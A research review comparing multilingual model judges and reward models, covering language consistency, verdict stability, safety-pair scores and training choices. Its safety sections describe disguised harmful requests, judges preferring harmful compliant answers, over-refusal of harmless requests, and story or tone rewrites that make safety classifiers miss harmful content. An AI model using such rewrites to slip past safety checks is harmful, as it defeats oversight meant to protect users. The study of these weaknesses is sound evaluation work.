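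MM-Eval's Language Hallucination pairs avoid the problem of clumsy translation because GPT-4o wrote the answers directly in each language and human reviewers corrected them. A judge only has to detect the foreign words in the rejected copy. In Pombal and colleagues' run, Prometheus 2 7B's scores were consistent with guessing in six of seven languages and Glider's in five. In Spanish, Prometheus 2 7B picks the better answer in 88% of M-RewardBench's Chat pairs but the clean text in only 56% of the Language Hallucination pairs. It can evidently do well on Chat without reliably detecting foreign words. Son and colleagues again report a higher average for the same judge, 65% compared with 51%, so its failure may be less complete than Pombal and colleagues' run suggests.

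MM-Eval can't be used to check whether the judges' worst languages on M-RewardBench are also their worst on a second benchmark, because its five core subsets have no Hebrew, Hindi, Greek, Persian or Turkish. Of Prometheus 2 7B's five weak languages, only Arabic appears in those subsets.

### The same reading test in 122 languages

A judge may rank two Amharic answers correctly but give them scores that don't mean the same as they would in English, and accuracy on pairs wouldn't reveal this. Son and colleagues check for this in their Language Consistency test, which uses reading-comprehension tests that human translators put into 122 languages. In each language, the judge scores intact and scrambled versions of 50 items. In a scrambled version, the passage, question and answer choices don't belong together. They calculate the Language Consistency Index by dividing the gap between the two versions'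 average scores in each language by the judge's largest gap, then averaging the results.

The index measures only how even the gaps are across languages, so readers also need to know how large the gaps are. A judge that barely separates intact tests from scrambled ones, scoring them 3.1 and 2.9 in every language, would still get a perfect 1.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI's models scored near or above 0.8, while the open judges, including both Prometheus 2 models, and the open reward models mostly scored no higher than 0.6. Part of this difference could be noise. With only 50 items per language, chance will usually make the largest of the 122 gaps too large, and dividing by it lowers the index. The effect is stronger for a judge whose scores vary more from item to item.

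Son and colleagues ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and plotted the scores given by GPT-4, Prometheus 2 8x7B and a reward model called Skywork. As the languages became rarer, all three gave lower scores to good test answers and higher scores to bad ones. Hada and colleagues had earlier reported that model judges are often too generous in low-resource languages (those with little text to train on), but in this test the judges were generous only to bad answers.

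The averages move toward the middle of the scale, which could reflect a mix of 1s and 5s rather than many 3s. Son and colleagues give two examples of such scores from Prometheus 2 8x7B. It gave an intact test a 5 in English, with feedback that called the question clear and relevant, but gave the same test a 1 in Malayalam, with feedback that the question had nothing to do with the passage. It gave a scrambled test a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, where the feedback praised how well the passage supported the question. The written feedback doesn't protect against these errors, because it was as fluent and specific when it was wrong.

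Compressed scores are a problem for anyone who compares languages. If a company's chatbot averages 4.4 in English and 3.6 in Amharic, the company may conclude that the chatbot needs work in Amharic, even though the judge would have given equally good Amharic answers lower scores. Tracking progress within one language is a little safer, but improvements will look too small. If the judge separates intact from scrambled tests by 3 points in English but by only 1 in Amharic, an improvement that raises the English score by 3 points would raise the Amharic score by only about 1.

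### Whether a verdict survives translation

Equal accuracy in two languages doesn't mean equal verdicts. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs in English and 80% in Korean could be wrong about different pairs each time, and then its correctness would change on 40% of them. Gureja and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two sets of verdicts agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a judge gives the same verdict in English and Korean on 80% of pairs and the agreement expected by chance is 50%, kappa is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

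None of the tested models reached a consistency score of 1 across languages, and the more accurate models were not always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6% accuracy over the 23 languages and Llama 3 70B averaged 71.8%, but Llama's verdicts changed less from one language to another. Most disagreements were in Chat. Verdicts were more consistent in Reasoning and Safety, where the right answer depends less on taste.

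Glider and Prometheus 2 were not tested in this way, but their accuracies set a minimum for how many of their verdicts changed between languages. Prometheus 2 7B's accuracy on the Chat pairs was 24 percentage points lower in Hebrew than in Spanish, so its verdict must have changed on at least 24% of them. Between Spanish and Turkish, at least 27% of Glider's Safety verdicts must have changed. The true shares are probably higher, since some verdicts will have changed from wrong to right, offsetting some of the changes from right to wrong.

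Newer judges don't seem to have solved this. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu as part of the evidence that even strong judges struggle to be consistent across languages, especially low-resource ones. The paper's alternative is OmniScore, a family of scoring models with fewer than a billion parameters. They return four numbers, for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness, without written feedback. The training data contains about 564,000 examples in 107 languages, and the human-rated test set has 8,617 items in six languages.

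OmniScore always gives the same text the same score, which removes one source of inconsistency, but it may still score an answer and its Hindi translation differently. GPT-4.1 supplied the training labels, and if it scores some languages more harshly or leniently than others, OmniScore will probably learn to do the same. Alam and colleagues checked the labels against human ratings and found strong agreement overall, but an overall figure can hide a bias in a single language.

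## Safety pairs: when a judge prefers the harmful answer

A judge may read two answers without difficulty and still choose the wrong one because its standard differs from the test's. The clearest cases come from MM-Eval's Safety subset, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose the answer marked as right in 7.8% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### A refusal against an answer that helps

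Son and colleagues took harmful requests and harmful answers to them from the test set of WildGuard, a model that detects unsafe content. The requests are adversarial, meaning they hide the harmful part inside something that looks innocent, such as a story. To get the right answers, they told GPT-4o-mini to refuse and explain why in detail, then ran the refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter.

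In an invented safety pair, a user who claims to be writing a novel asks for the letter a swindler uses to talk a pensioner out of her savings. In the right answer, the model declines, explains that the letter would work on real people, and offers to write the scene in which the pensioner's daughter discovers the fraud. The wrong answer is a complete, persuasive letter.

If the grading prompt asks which answer is more helpful and follows the user's instruction, the letter is the better answer. A judge that applies this criterion consistently will be wrong on nearly every pair. Son and colleagues suspect that most models scored near or below chance because the requests are adversarial. That could explain scores near chance, since a judge that misses the danger has no reason to prefer the refusal. To score below about 50%, it must also prefer the answer that complies.

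Two teams have published scores on these pairs by language. Each language has only about 90 pairs, so a score between 40% and 60% for any one language is consistent with guessing.

| Judge | Tested by | English | Average of ten languages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MM-Eval team | 6.5 | 7.8 | 4.3 (Arabic) | 15.1 (Basque) |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | MM-Eval team | 41.3 | 37.6 | 31.2 (Basque, Korean) | 47.8 (Vietnamese) |
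| Prometheus 2 7B | MM-Eval team | 64.5 | 47.7 | 22.6 (Thai) | 64.5 (English, Galician) |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | MM-Eval team | 89.2 | 61.4 | 32.3 (Basque) | 89.2 (English) |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | M-Prometheus team | 57.6 | 51.6 | 38.7 (Basque) | 57.6 (English) |
| Prometheus 2 7B | M-Prometheus team | 75.5 | 68.1 | 48.4 (Swahili) | 79.6 (Korean) |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | M-Prometheus team | 88.0 | 65.8 | 38.7 (Basque) | 88.0 (English) |
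| Glider | M-Prometheus team | 71.7 | 49.6 | 36.3 (Thai) | 71.7 (English) |
| Hercule | M-Prometheus team | 24.5 | 30.0 | 17.7 (Swahili) | 39.0 (Thai) |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-7B | M-Prometheus team | 84.8 | 71.8 | 40.9 (Swahili) | 86.5 (Galician) |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-14B | M-Prometheus team | 56.5 | 50.5 | 34.4 (Basque) | 60.4 (Thai) |
| M-Prometheus 14B | M-Prometheus team | 90.2 | 95.6 | 90.2 (English) | 98.9 (Thai, Vietnamese) |

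Hercule scores below chance in all ten languages. It was trained for six other languages, so Pombal and colleagues used the best of its six versions, which still usually preferred the harmful answer. The team's code seems to have given half credit for ties, so ties wouldn't explain the below-chance scores.

Glider clearly prefers refusals in English and Italian but prefers harmful answers in Thai. These opposite preferences offset each other in its average of 50%, which is also the score expected from guessing.

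### Missing the harm or accepting it

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, split a safety verdict into two steps:

f(x | s) = g(h(x), s)

Here x is the text, and h(x) is the judge's assessment of the kind of harm involved, if any, and its severity. The safety policy is s, and g applies it to that assessment to reach a verdict. A judge that classifies the swindler's letter as harmless fiction fails at h because it lacks ability. A judge that identifies the letter as a usable fraud but rates it acceptable for a novelist differs from the test at g because it applies a different standard.

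Several comparisons suggest that the standard matters more, at least in languages that the judge reads well. On safety pairs, untuned Qwen2.5-14B scores below untuned Qwen2.5-7B in nine of the ten languages. In Arabic, the larger model scores 43% and the smaller one 76%. The larger model isn't worse at reading Arabic, since it scores 76% on MM-Eval's Language Hallucination pairs in that language, while the smaller one scores 49%. In English, the larger model beats the smaller one on Chat, Linguistics and Reasoning but trails it by 28 points on Safety.

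Son and colleagues' results for reward models show the same thing. FsfairX, OffsetBias and Skywork all have 8 billion parameters and a Llama 3 or 3.1 backbone. They score 78%, 74% and 75% on MM-Eval's Reasoning pairs, but 14%, 25% and 82% on its Safety pairs. Models so similar in size and reasoning are unlikely to differ that much in their ability to recognise harm. Their training probably taught them to prefer different kinds of answers.

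GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also score about the same in every language. In the MM-Eval team's run, GPT-4o's scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points across the ten languages, and sampling alone would produce about 5. GPT-3.5's scores have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 from sampling alone. If these models failed because they didn't understand the requests, they should fail more often in Swahili than in English.

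People don't all share the benchmark's standard either, since many of the native speakers who checked M-RewardBench's labels also preferred the harmful answer.

But the standard can't explain why one judge's score changes so much between languages. The standard deviation of Prometheus 2 8x7B's scores across languages is 18 points, more than three times what sampling would produce. (The MM-Eval paper reports 6.3 points for the 7B model, but the per-language scores in the paper give about 16.) The low scores are concentrated in Basque and Swahili, which have little training text. M-Prometheus 3B scores 87% in English but 37% in Basque and 38% in Swahili, and untuned Qwen2.5-7B also scores lowest in those two languages.

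A judge that understood no Basque would score near 50%, not 37%. These judges can probably tell which Basque answer does what the user asked, but not which one is harmful, so they choose the more helpful one. Low scores in the weakest languages therefore reflect both limited ability in the language and a preference for helpful answers.

### The refusals are also better written

Son and colleagues acknowledge that the refusals in the pairs are more fluent than the harmful answers, based on their own checks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language, while the harmful answers were translated with Google Translate. A judge could therefore choose the refusal for its style. Son and colleagues argue that the labels are still valid because the refusal is both safer and more fluent, but this doesn't show that a judge with a high score paid attention to safety.

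The English pairs offer a partial check because their harmful answers weren't translated. Nine of the twelve models in the MM-Eval paper score higher in English than on average, whereas judges should do worst in English if fluency explained the high scores. So for most judges, the flaw doesn't explain the good results, and the poor results in other languages would probably be even worse without it. Glider, for example, prefers the harmful answer in Thai even though the refusal is better written.

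Tulu 2.5, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, is an exception. It chose the refusal in 15% of the English pairs and 80% of the Thai ones. The harmful answers probably lost on quality in Thai because their translations are clumsy. The model is unlikely to recognise danger better in Thai than in English.

M-Prometheus 14B also scores lowest in English, although the six-point gap to its average in the other languages could be due to chance. It was trained partly on grading translations, which may have made it more sensitive to clumsy ones. It prefers the refusal in 90% of the English pairs, where translation plays no part, but bad translation may partly explain its 95% in Basque and Swahili.

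### When refusing is the wrong answer

MM-Eval's Safety subset can't reveal a judge that prefers refusals too often. RewardBench's Safety category can, because such a judge loses points on the third of its requests that are harmless. M-RewardBench inherits this mix, and Arabic is in both multilingual tests. These are Pombal and colleagues' Safety scores in that language:

| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
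|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 53.3 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-14B | 82.3 | 43.5 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 82.3 | 93.5 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0 | 76.1 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 74.3 | 57.6 |
| Hercule | 63.9 | 27.7 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 63.0 | 76.6 |
| Glider | 62.6 | 45.7 |

M-RewardBench and MM-Eval rank the judges in almost unrelated orders. M-Prometheus 14B and its untuned backbone got the same number of pairs right on M-RewardBench but scored 50 points apart on MM-Eval.

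To reach 82% overall on M-RewardBench, Qwen2.5-14B must have preferred the refusal for at least 72% of the dangerous requests, even if it got every harmless one right. On MM-Eval, it did so for only 43%. It therefore usually prefers a refusal when the request is openly dangerous, but not when the danger is disguised. It may fail to recognize the disguised danger, though this would be hard to reconcile with the smaller Qwen model's 76%, unless that model rejects anything that sounds alarming.

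M-Prometheus 14B may have the opposite problem. If it preferred the refusal as often for M-RewardBench's dangerous requests as it did on MM-Eval, it must have chosen correctly for only about 60% of the harmless ones. This is an estimate, because Pombal and colleagues don't report the two kinds of request separately, but it is a reason to doubt that 96% on MM-Eval means near-perfect safety grading. A test of safety grading would need disguised requests of both kinds, with each harmful request matched to a similar harmless one.

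### Two scores for Prometheus 2 7B

Prometheus 2 7B averages 48% in one team's run and 68% in the other's, and neither paper explains the difference. The gap is widest in Thai (23% and 68%) and Arabic (31% and 77%).

Son and colleagues used the code from the Prometheus 2 paper, while Pombal and colleagues used the benchmarks' own code where it was available. The scores from Son's team are whole numbers of correct answers out of 93 in every language, although the published test has between 89 and 93 pairs per language. The scores from Pombal's team include half points, such as 69.5 out of 92 in English.

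Half credit can't account for the gap. In Thai, Prometheus 2 7B got 21 of 93 pairs right in the first run. Half a point for each of the other 72 would have raised its score only to 61%, so the model must have reversed many of its verdicts between the two runs.

The most likely cause is the criterion in the prompt. The Prometheus 2 prompt includes one for every comparison, and neither paper prints the one it used. In the first run, the 7B model did 20 points worse on Safety but 10 points better on Reasoning, so the setup didn't make it worse in every category. A criterion that stressed helpfulness or correctness could have had both effects. The 8x7B model shows the same pattern more weakly, scoring 61% on Safety and 69% on Reasoning in the first run, and 66% and 60% in the second. This explanation is a guess, but anyone with the pairs could test it by running the judge with a criterion about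 helpfulness and again with one about harm.

### Asking a judge to apply another standard

If a judge scores low because of the standard it applies, the obvious remedy is to write the desired standard into the prompt. Alloula and colleagues tested this on 13 judges, most of them general-purpose models and three fine-tuned for safety. The judges labeled users' requests as safe or unsafe under a stated policy. One data set contained 779 requests and answers in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

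Removing the policy from the prompt changed accuracy by at most about two points, which suggests that the judges were already using their own standard. The team then tried two altered policies. Under the first, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the second, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. Following these policies required changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

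The judges could understand such rules. When the team kept the definitions but removed all mention of safety, asking only for "class 1" or "class 2", the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most also made no mistakes under an absurd policy that banned only ball sports, although two of the three safety-specific judges did badly on it. This is the best evidence that a judge's safety verdicts depend on its built-in standard as well as its ability.

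The study also found that the judges sometimes lacked knowledge they needed. For 194 English requests containing recent slang or references to recent events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. This problem is easier to fix than a judge's built-in standard because the missing knowledge can be added to the prompt.

The 13 judges labelled single texts, whereas judges in MM-Eval choose between two answers. Prometheus 2 and Glider were also built to follow any criterion the user supplies, so they might adapt better. But changes to the first Prometheus's prompt mostly had no effect on its judgments.

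### Harmless changes of style

Judges built for safety can also change their verdicts when only the style of an answer changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels in at least 99% of cases. The stories had the largest effect, and the table shows the percentage of errors before and after that rewrite.

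| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | As a story | Harmless answers flagged: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, 13B | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

With answers in story form, three of the four judges missed more harmful answers and also flagged fewer harmless ones. The story form seems to have made them more lenient in general, on top of any loss of accuracy. The fourth judge, LLaMA Guard, became slightly stricter. With 50 answers of each kind, the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise in misses is 12 answers, too many to put down to chance, but WildGuard's rise is only five. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24% and barely affected the other judges. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

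Smaller changes have smaller effects. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, left 600 answers intact and added text that changed only the tone. This reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, but at most 0.6% for the other model judges. The 2.1% is small, but it is about four times the rate at which GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict when it graded identical text again. Text written to mislead a judge can have a much larger effect.

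The wording of the grading prompt also affects a judge's scores. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between the scores a safety judge gave full outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after its instructions were paraphrased. The scores under one wording therefore account for only about 45% of the variation under the other. The correlation doesn't show how many answers switched between safe and harmful, because it can be low even when nearly all the scores are close to 0.

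A better prompt can also help. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini made far fewer errors with a second prompt that told it to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content. This is compatible with the finding by Alloula and colleagues that judges resist instructions about safety, because the altered policies in that study told judges to give up a familiar standard, while the second prompt told GPT-4o-mini to apply one more strictly.

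## Changing the backbone and the training data

Users can reword a judge's prompt, but its developers choose the backbone and training data. While building M-Prometheus, Pombal and colleagues varied these choices one at a time. They also ran untuned Qwen2.5 on the same tests, so their tables show how the backbone scored before and after judge training.

### One recipe on four backbones

The team trained four general-purpose models on the English data of Prometheus 2. Mistral 7B is the backbone of Prometheus 2 7B, and Qwen2.5-7B later became the backbone of M-Prometheus 7B. EuroLLM 9B, which covers all the official languages of the EU, and Aya Expanse 8B were designed to be multilingual. For simplicity, the team trained each model on both scoring and comparing, instead of merging a model trained on scoring with one trained on comparing. That may be why its Mistral judge gets 64.5% on M-RewardBench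 while the released Prometheus 2 7B gets 67.3%.

The table shows accuracy on M-RewardBench in percent, averaged over 23 languages. The last column is a correlation from a separate test of literary translation.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | All pairs | Literary translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained | 79 | 43 | 68 | 64 | 64.5 | 0.07 |
| EuroLLM 9B, trained | 85 | 45 | 74 | 79 | 72.5 | 0.24 |
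| Aya Expanse 8B, trained | 86 | 43 | 76 | 79 | 73.3 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 87 | 49 | 84 | 80 | 78.2 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 93 | 52 | 82 | 78 | 78.0 | 0.18 |

Replacing Mistral with Qwen adds nearly 14 points. The two multilingual models score between the two, although both are larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Pombal and colleagues conclude that more non-English text in a backbone's original training does not necessarily make it a better judge.

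Qwen leads EuroLLM and Aya in total score, but about four fifths of that lead comes from Reasoning, which makes up half of the pairs and consists mostly of code. The lead on Chat is only one or two points, so the ranking mostly reflects skill at code and mathematics. In the ten official EU languages on the test, the EuroLLM and Qwen judges both average 89% on Chat. EuroLLM's lowest Chat scores are in Vietnamese, Hebrew, Indonesian and Persian, none of which is an EU language. A team grading ordinary chat in Greek or Romanian could therefore choose EuroLLM without losing accuracy.

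The best backbone also depends on which property matters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports inconsistency scores of 0.22 for untuned Llama-3.1-8B and 0.43 for untuned Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen's judgments contradicted each other considerably more often.

### What judge training added

The last two rows of the table show Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on about 300,000 English grading examples, a comparison that Pombal and colleagues leave to readers. The training gave almost no benefit on pairs. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 78.2% on M-RewardBench, while the English RewardBench average fell from 78.2% to 77.7% and the MM-Eval score fell from 66.1% to 64.6%. The tables give one score per setting, with no repeat runs, so changes this small mean very little.

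However, accuracy on Chat and Chat Hard fell in all 23 languages. The largest Chat drop was in Japanese, from 91% to 80%. Reasoning and Safety rose by about two points each, which offset these losses in the overall score because the two categories contain three quarters of the pairs. If each category counted equally, training would have lowered the score by 1.5 points.

Grading literary translation is a different story. LitEval contains machine translations of book excerpts, between English, German and Chinese, with ratings by students. The judge scores each translation without seeing a reference translation, and the researchers compare its ranking with the human one using Kendall's correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is

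τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of translations that the judge and the humans put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Untuned Qwen2.5-7B's 0.18 means that it got about 59% of these pairs in the right order, and the 0.28 after training means about 64%. GPT-4o's 0.39 means about 70%. The gain was uneven: German to Chinese rose from 0.07 to 0.32, while English to German fell from 0.33 to 0.29.

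English grading data probably helps with Chinese translations but not with English chat because the test formats differ. LitEval requires a score, whereas M-RewardBench requires a choice between two answers. A general-purpose model can often pick the better of two answers without special training. Using a five-point scale consistently is harder, and a model that gives nearly every translation a 4 cannot rank them. The same training also made Qwen better at picking the best of many drafts by score. Hercule, which was trained only to score, fits this explanation too. It averages 49% on MM-Eval's pairs, which is chance level, but its correlation on LitEval is 0.35, about twice that of untuned Qwen2.5-7B.

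This does not always hold. Selene Mini's developers reported that it scored 14 points higher on RewardBench than untuned Llama-3.1-8B. Their training data was larger and much more varied than Prometheus 2's.

Two studies from autumn 2026 examine what the training changes. *Beyond Scores* (2026) compared Themis, a fine-tuned judge of summaries, with the Llama-3-8B model underneath it. The researchers altered news summaries in eight ways and traced which layers of the network passed the change on to the rating. The main route was the same in both models. Training mostly suppressed the direct influence of the earlier layers, which fell from 0.056 to 0.010 on the study's scale, and the rating settled at layer 26 instead of layer 28. The untuned model changed its rating for only about 39% of the altered summaries, while Themis did so much more often. In this one pair of models, judge training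 refined a rating mechanism that Llama already had.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows a drawback of training. The team trained two models to find the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B found the right step in 51% of the records and Qwen2.5-1.5B in 5.5%. After training, both found it in at least 310 of 311 records held back for testing. The team then altered the records with a change called "Task continued", which left the faulty step where it was. The trained judges' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points, while untuned Qwen3-8B's fell by 4.5. Whenever a trained judge's answer changed from right to wrong, it moved to a later step, usually towards the end of the record. The judges had probably learned where errors tend to occur in these records rather than how to recognise them. A test on held-back records from the same source could not have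 revealed this.

### Three models on one backbone

Flow Judge and Glider are both built on Phi-3.5-mini, so they would score alike if the backbone alone determined performance. Deshpande and colleagues ran all three models. The RewardBench and M-RewardBench figures are percentages, and the other two rows are correlations with reference scores.

| Test | Phi-3.5-mini, untuned | Flow Judge | Glider |
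|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 84.4 | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 45.1 | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 71.7 | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 75.9 | 65.7 | 88.8 |
| M-RewardBench | – | 64.0 | 77.7 |
| Scoring tests, average | 0.328 | 0.422 | 0.534 |
| BigGen Bench, ten languages | 0.290 | 0.410 | 0.545 |

On Reasoning, one set of training data lowered Phi's accuracy by ten points and the other raised it by thirteen. The two resulting Phi judges are 14 points apart on M-RewardBench, as are the Mistral and Qwen judges, which share training data but have different backbones. Pombal and colleagues' claim that the backbone is the main driver of a judge's accuracy therefore holds for the data they used, but the choice of data can matter just as much.

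A plausible reason for the gap in Reasoning is that Glider's generated training data includes both code and prose to be graded. Nobody has tested this by removing the code.

The disputed results are Glider's, which its own developers reported. Pombal and colleagues found an average of 70.5% for Glider on M-RewardBench, which would halve its lead over Flow Judge. But Flow Judge's loss on Reasoning, about 146 of 1,431 pairs, doesn't depend on Glider.

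The last two rows support the idea that judge training mainly helps with scoring. Glider's correlations are much higher than Phi's, even on the multilingual part of BigGen Bench, although Glider's judge training was in English. Some of the gain may come from more usable output. On MT-Bench's pairs, untuned Phi had an F1 score of 22%, lower than guessing would normally give, and Flow Judge had 55%. Phi may have done so badly on these easy-looking comparisons because it often didn't return a clear verdict.

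### Hercule: translating the training data

A developer who wants a judge for Hindi or Telugu can translate an English training set, as Doddapaneni and colleagues did for Hercule. They used GPT-4o to translate only the instructions and graded answers of the Feedback Collection into six languages, with 100,000 examples per language, and trained a separate Llama-3.1-8B for each language. Experts checked 100 translations per language and rejected fewer than 5%.

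The team tested the judges on RECON, a set of 500 human-written prompts. GPT-4o answered each one, aiming for a given score from 1 to 5, and human translators corrected the translations. The table shows how closely the judges' scores agree with those target scores, measured by weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as partly right.

| Training | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
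|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| French only | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Bengali only | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| The language of the test | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, no judge training | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On average, translated data raised agreement from 0.50 to 0.73, and Hercule beat GPT-4o. A judge trained on French answers reached 0.69 in Hindi, compared with 0.08 for the judge trained on English answers. The French data could have taught Llama to compare an answer in one language with a reference answer in another, which never happens in the English data, but it can't have taught Llama any Hindi. In German and French, where English training already worked, translated data added only 0.04 to 0.06.

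RECON was built the same way as the training data, so it is close to an in-domain test. To test Hercule on more realistic answers, the team collected replies from three chatbots to 100 prompts per language and had native speakers score them. Hercule's correlation with the human scores was higher than GPT-4o's in Bengali (0.42 vs. 0.37), Telugu (0.74 vs. 0.62) and Urdu (0.78 vs. 0.67), but lower in Hindi (0.53 vs. 0.61). Only the larger gaps are informative with samples of this size, though it is encouraging that Hercule did better in three of the four languages.

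Training Hercule without reference answers lowered its average from 0.73 to about 0.66, a much smaller loss than in the first Prometheus paper. References translated into French did slightly worse than English ones (0.73 and 0.75). Merging the six models gave 0.72 and training one model on all six languages gave 0.69, so merging beat joint training, as it had for Prometheus 2. Because of awkward tokenization, about 20% of the Telugu examples and 5% of the Bengali ones exceeded the 4,096-token training limit, and Hercule does worst in Telugu.

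The backbone mattered for Hercule too. Trained on the same data, Gemma 7B averaged 0.39, while Llama-3.2-3B, less than half its size, averaged 0.71. Sarvam 2B, a model made for Indian languages, scored lower than Gemma 2B in Bengali, Hindi and Telugu. Doddapaneni and colleagues suspect that Sarvam's original training data was too narrow, since varied data that includes mathematics and code seems to improve reasoning in general.

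### M-Prometheus: writing the data in each language

Pombal and colleagues instead generated data directly in the target language. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the 1,000 rubrics from the first Prometheus and had it write new instructions and answers in French, Portuguese, Chinese, Greek and Hindi. Each language had 10,000 scoring examples and 10,000 comparisons, about half of them without a reference answer. Rubrics and feedback stayed in English.

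The final training data also includes 80,000 graded translations. Claude wrote 2,000 English source texts for each of eight target languages, then five translations of each text, ranging from very bad to very good. The team hoped that training on a task involving two languages would also improve other multilingual grading.

To separate the effects of these ingredients, the team added each one to the English data and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. For comparison, it also used a strong translation model, Tower-v2, to make a translated set in French, Portuguese and Chinese. The table shows percent accuracy on MM-Eval, averaged over the languages in each category, and the LitEval correlation.

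| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | Chat | Reasoning | Language Hallucination | Safety | LitEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 65 | 54 | 72 | 0.18 |
| English | 64 | 64 | 66 | 63 | 0.28 |
| English, graded translations | 65 | 64 | 74 | 70 | 0.42 |
| English, translated data in 3 languages | 64 | 64 | 58 | 61 | 0.22 |
| English, native data in 3 languages | 57 | 62 | 58 | 80 | 0.32 |
| English, native data in 5 languages | 59 | 54 | 62 | 89 | 0.34 |

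Training on graded translations helped the most and did the least harm. It raised the LitEval score sharply, as expected, and also made the judge better at noticing foreign words in a text. In Basque, which was in none of the training data, its score on this task rose from 50% to 75%. The skill carries over because bad translations often contain stray foreign words.

Native data mainly raised the Safety score, where a high score partly reflects a preference for refusals. When it covered five languages, it also cut the Reasoning score to near chance. None of the additions restored Chat to the untuned model's level. On M-RewardBench, all four trained judges with extra data scored between 76.9% and 78.2%, so the choice of added data made little difference there.

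These runs are weak evidence that the missing reference answers are not the main reason Prometheus 2 fails on Chat Hard. Half of the translated examples had no reference, yet the Chat Hard average over 23 languages was 48% with them and 49% with English data alone. However, examples without a reference made up less than a tenth of the translated run's data. With native data in five languages, the average rose to 52%, while Chat dropped from 87% to 84%. That looks more like a weaker preference for polished answers than better checking.

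With native data in three languages, the Chat Hard average was higher still, at 55%. But the M-RewardBench scores from that run, unlike those from the other runs, don't correspond to whole or half numbers of correct answers, so they may cover only part of the test.

### Why the two papers disagree about translation

Doddapaneni and colleagues found translated training data very effective. Pombal and colleagues found that it left M-RewardBench scores unchanged and lowered scores on MM-Eval by about two points, on LitEval from 0.28 to 0.22, and on English RewardBench by less than a tenth of a point.

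Their explanation is that Hercule's developers tested it only on translated scoring data, which resembled its training data. This is probably part of the reason, but the models also started from different levels. The English-trained Llama had nearly failed in Hindi, so it had much room to improve, whereas the English-trained Qwen already graded pairs in 23 languages about as well as it ever would. Hercule also learned from 100,000 examples in one language, while Qwen got 20,000 per language on top of a much larger English set. Hercule's 0.35 on LitEval is another reason to doubt that translated data is harmful in itself.

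Some evidence suggests that English data alone is often enough. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, trained reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs or on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. They used two backbones with 3 billion parameters and tested each model on a translated RewardBench. English training gave a higher average than training on the translations in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6 points. The largest gains were in Reasoning, including 27 points for the Llama model in Chinese. However, English training lowered Chinese Chat scores by 14 points with Llama and 11 with Qwen, and the Chinese averages excluding Reasoning were also lower.

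Hong and colleagues argue that English training preserves more of what the backbone knows. To measure this, they fed each model the same text in five languages, stacked the resulting internal representations into a matrix and computed

f = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₅)

where the σ are the matrix's singular values, largest first. If the model represents the text in the same way in every language, f is 1, and if the five representations are equally strong and unrelated, f is 0.2. English training kept f closest to its value in the untuned model, while Korean training raised it most. This fits the accuracy results, but so does a simpler explanation: machine translation may have garbled the code and mathematics in the training pairs. The study had no natively written data, so it can't separate the effect of the language from that of the translation. Its models also return only a number, so the result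 may not carry over to judges that write feedback.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found similar transfer on an easier task, checking whether an answer to a multiple-choice question matches the reference. A small judge trained in English was right 97.2% of the time in Arabic, and 20,000 multilingual examples raised that only to 97.8%.

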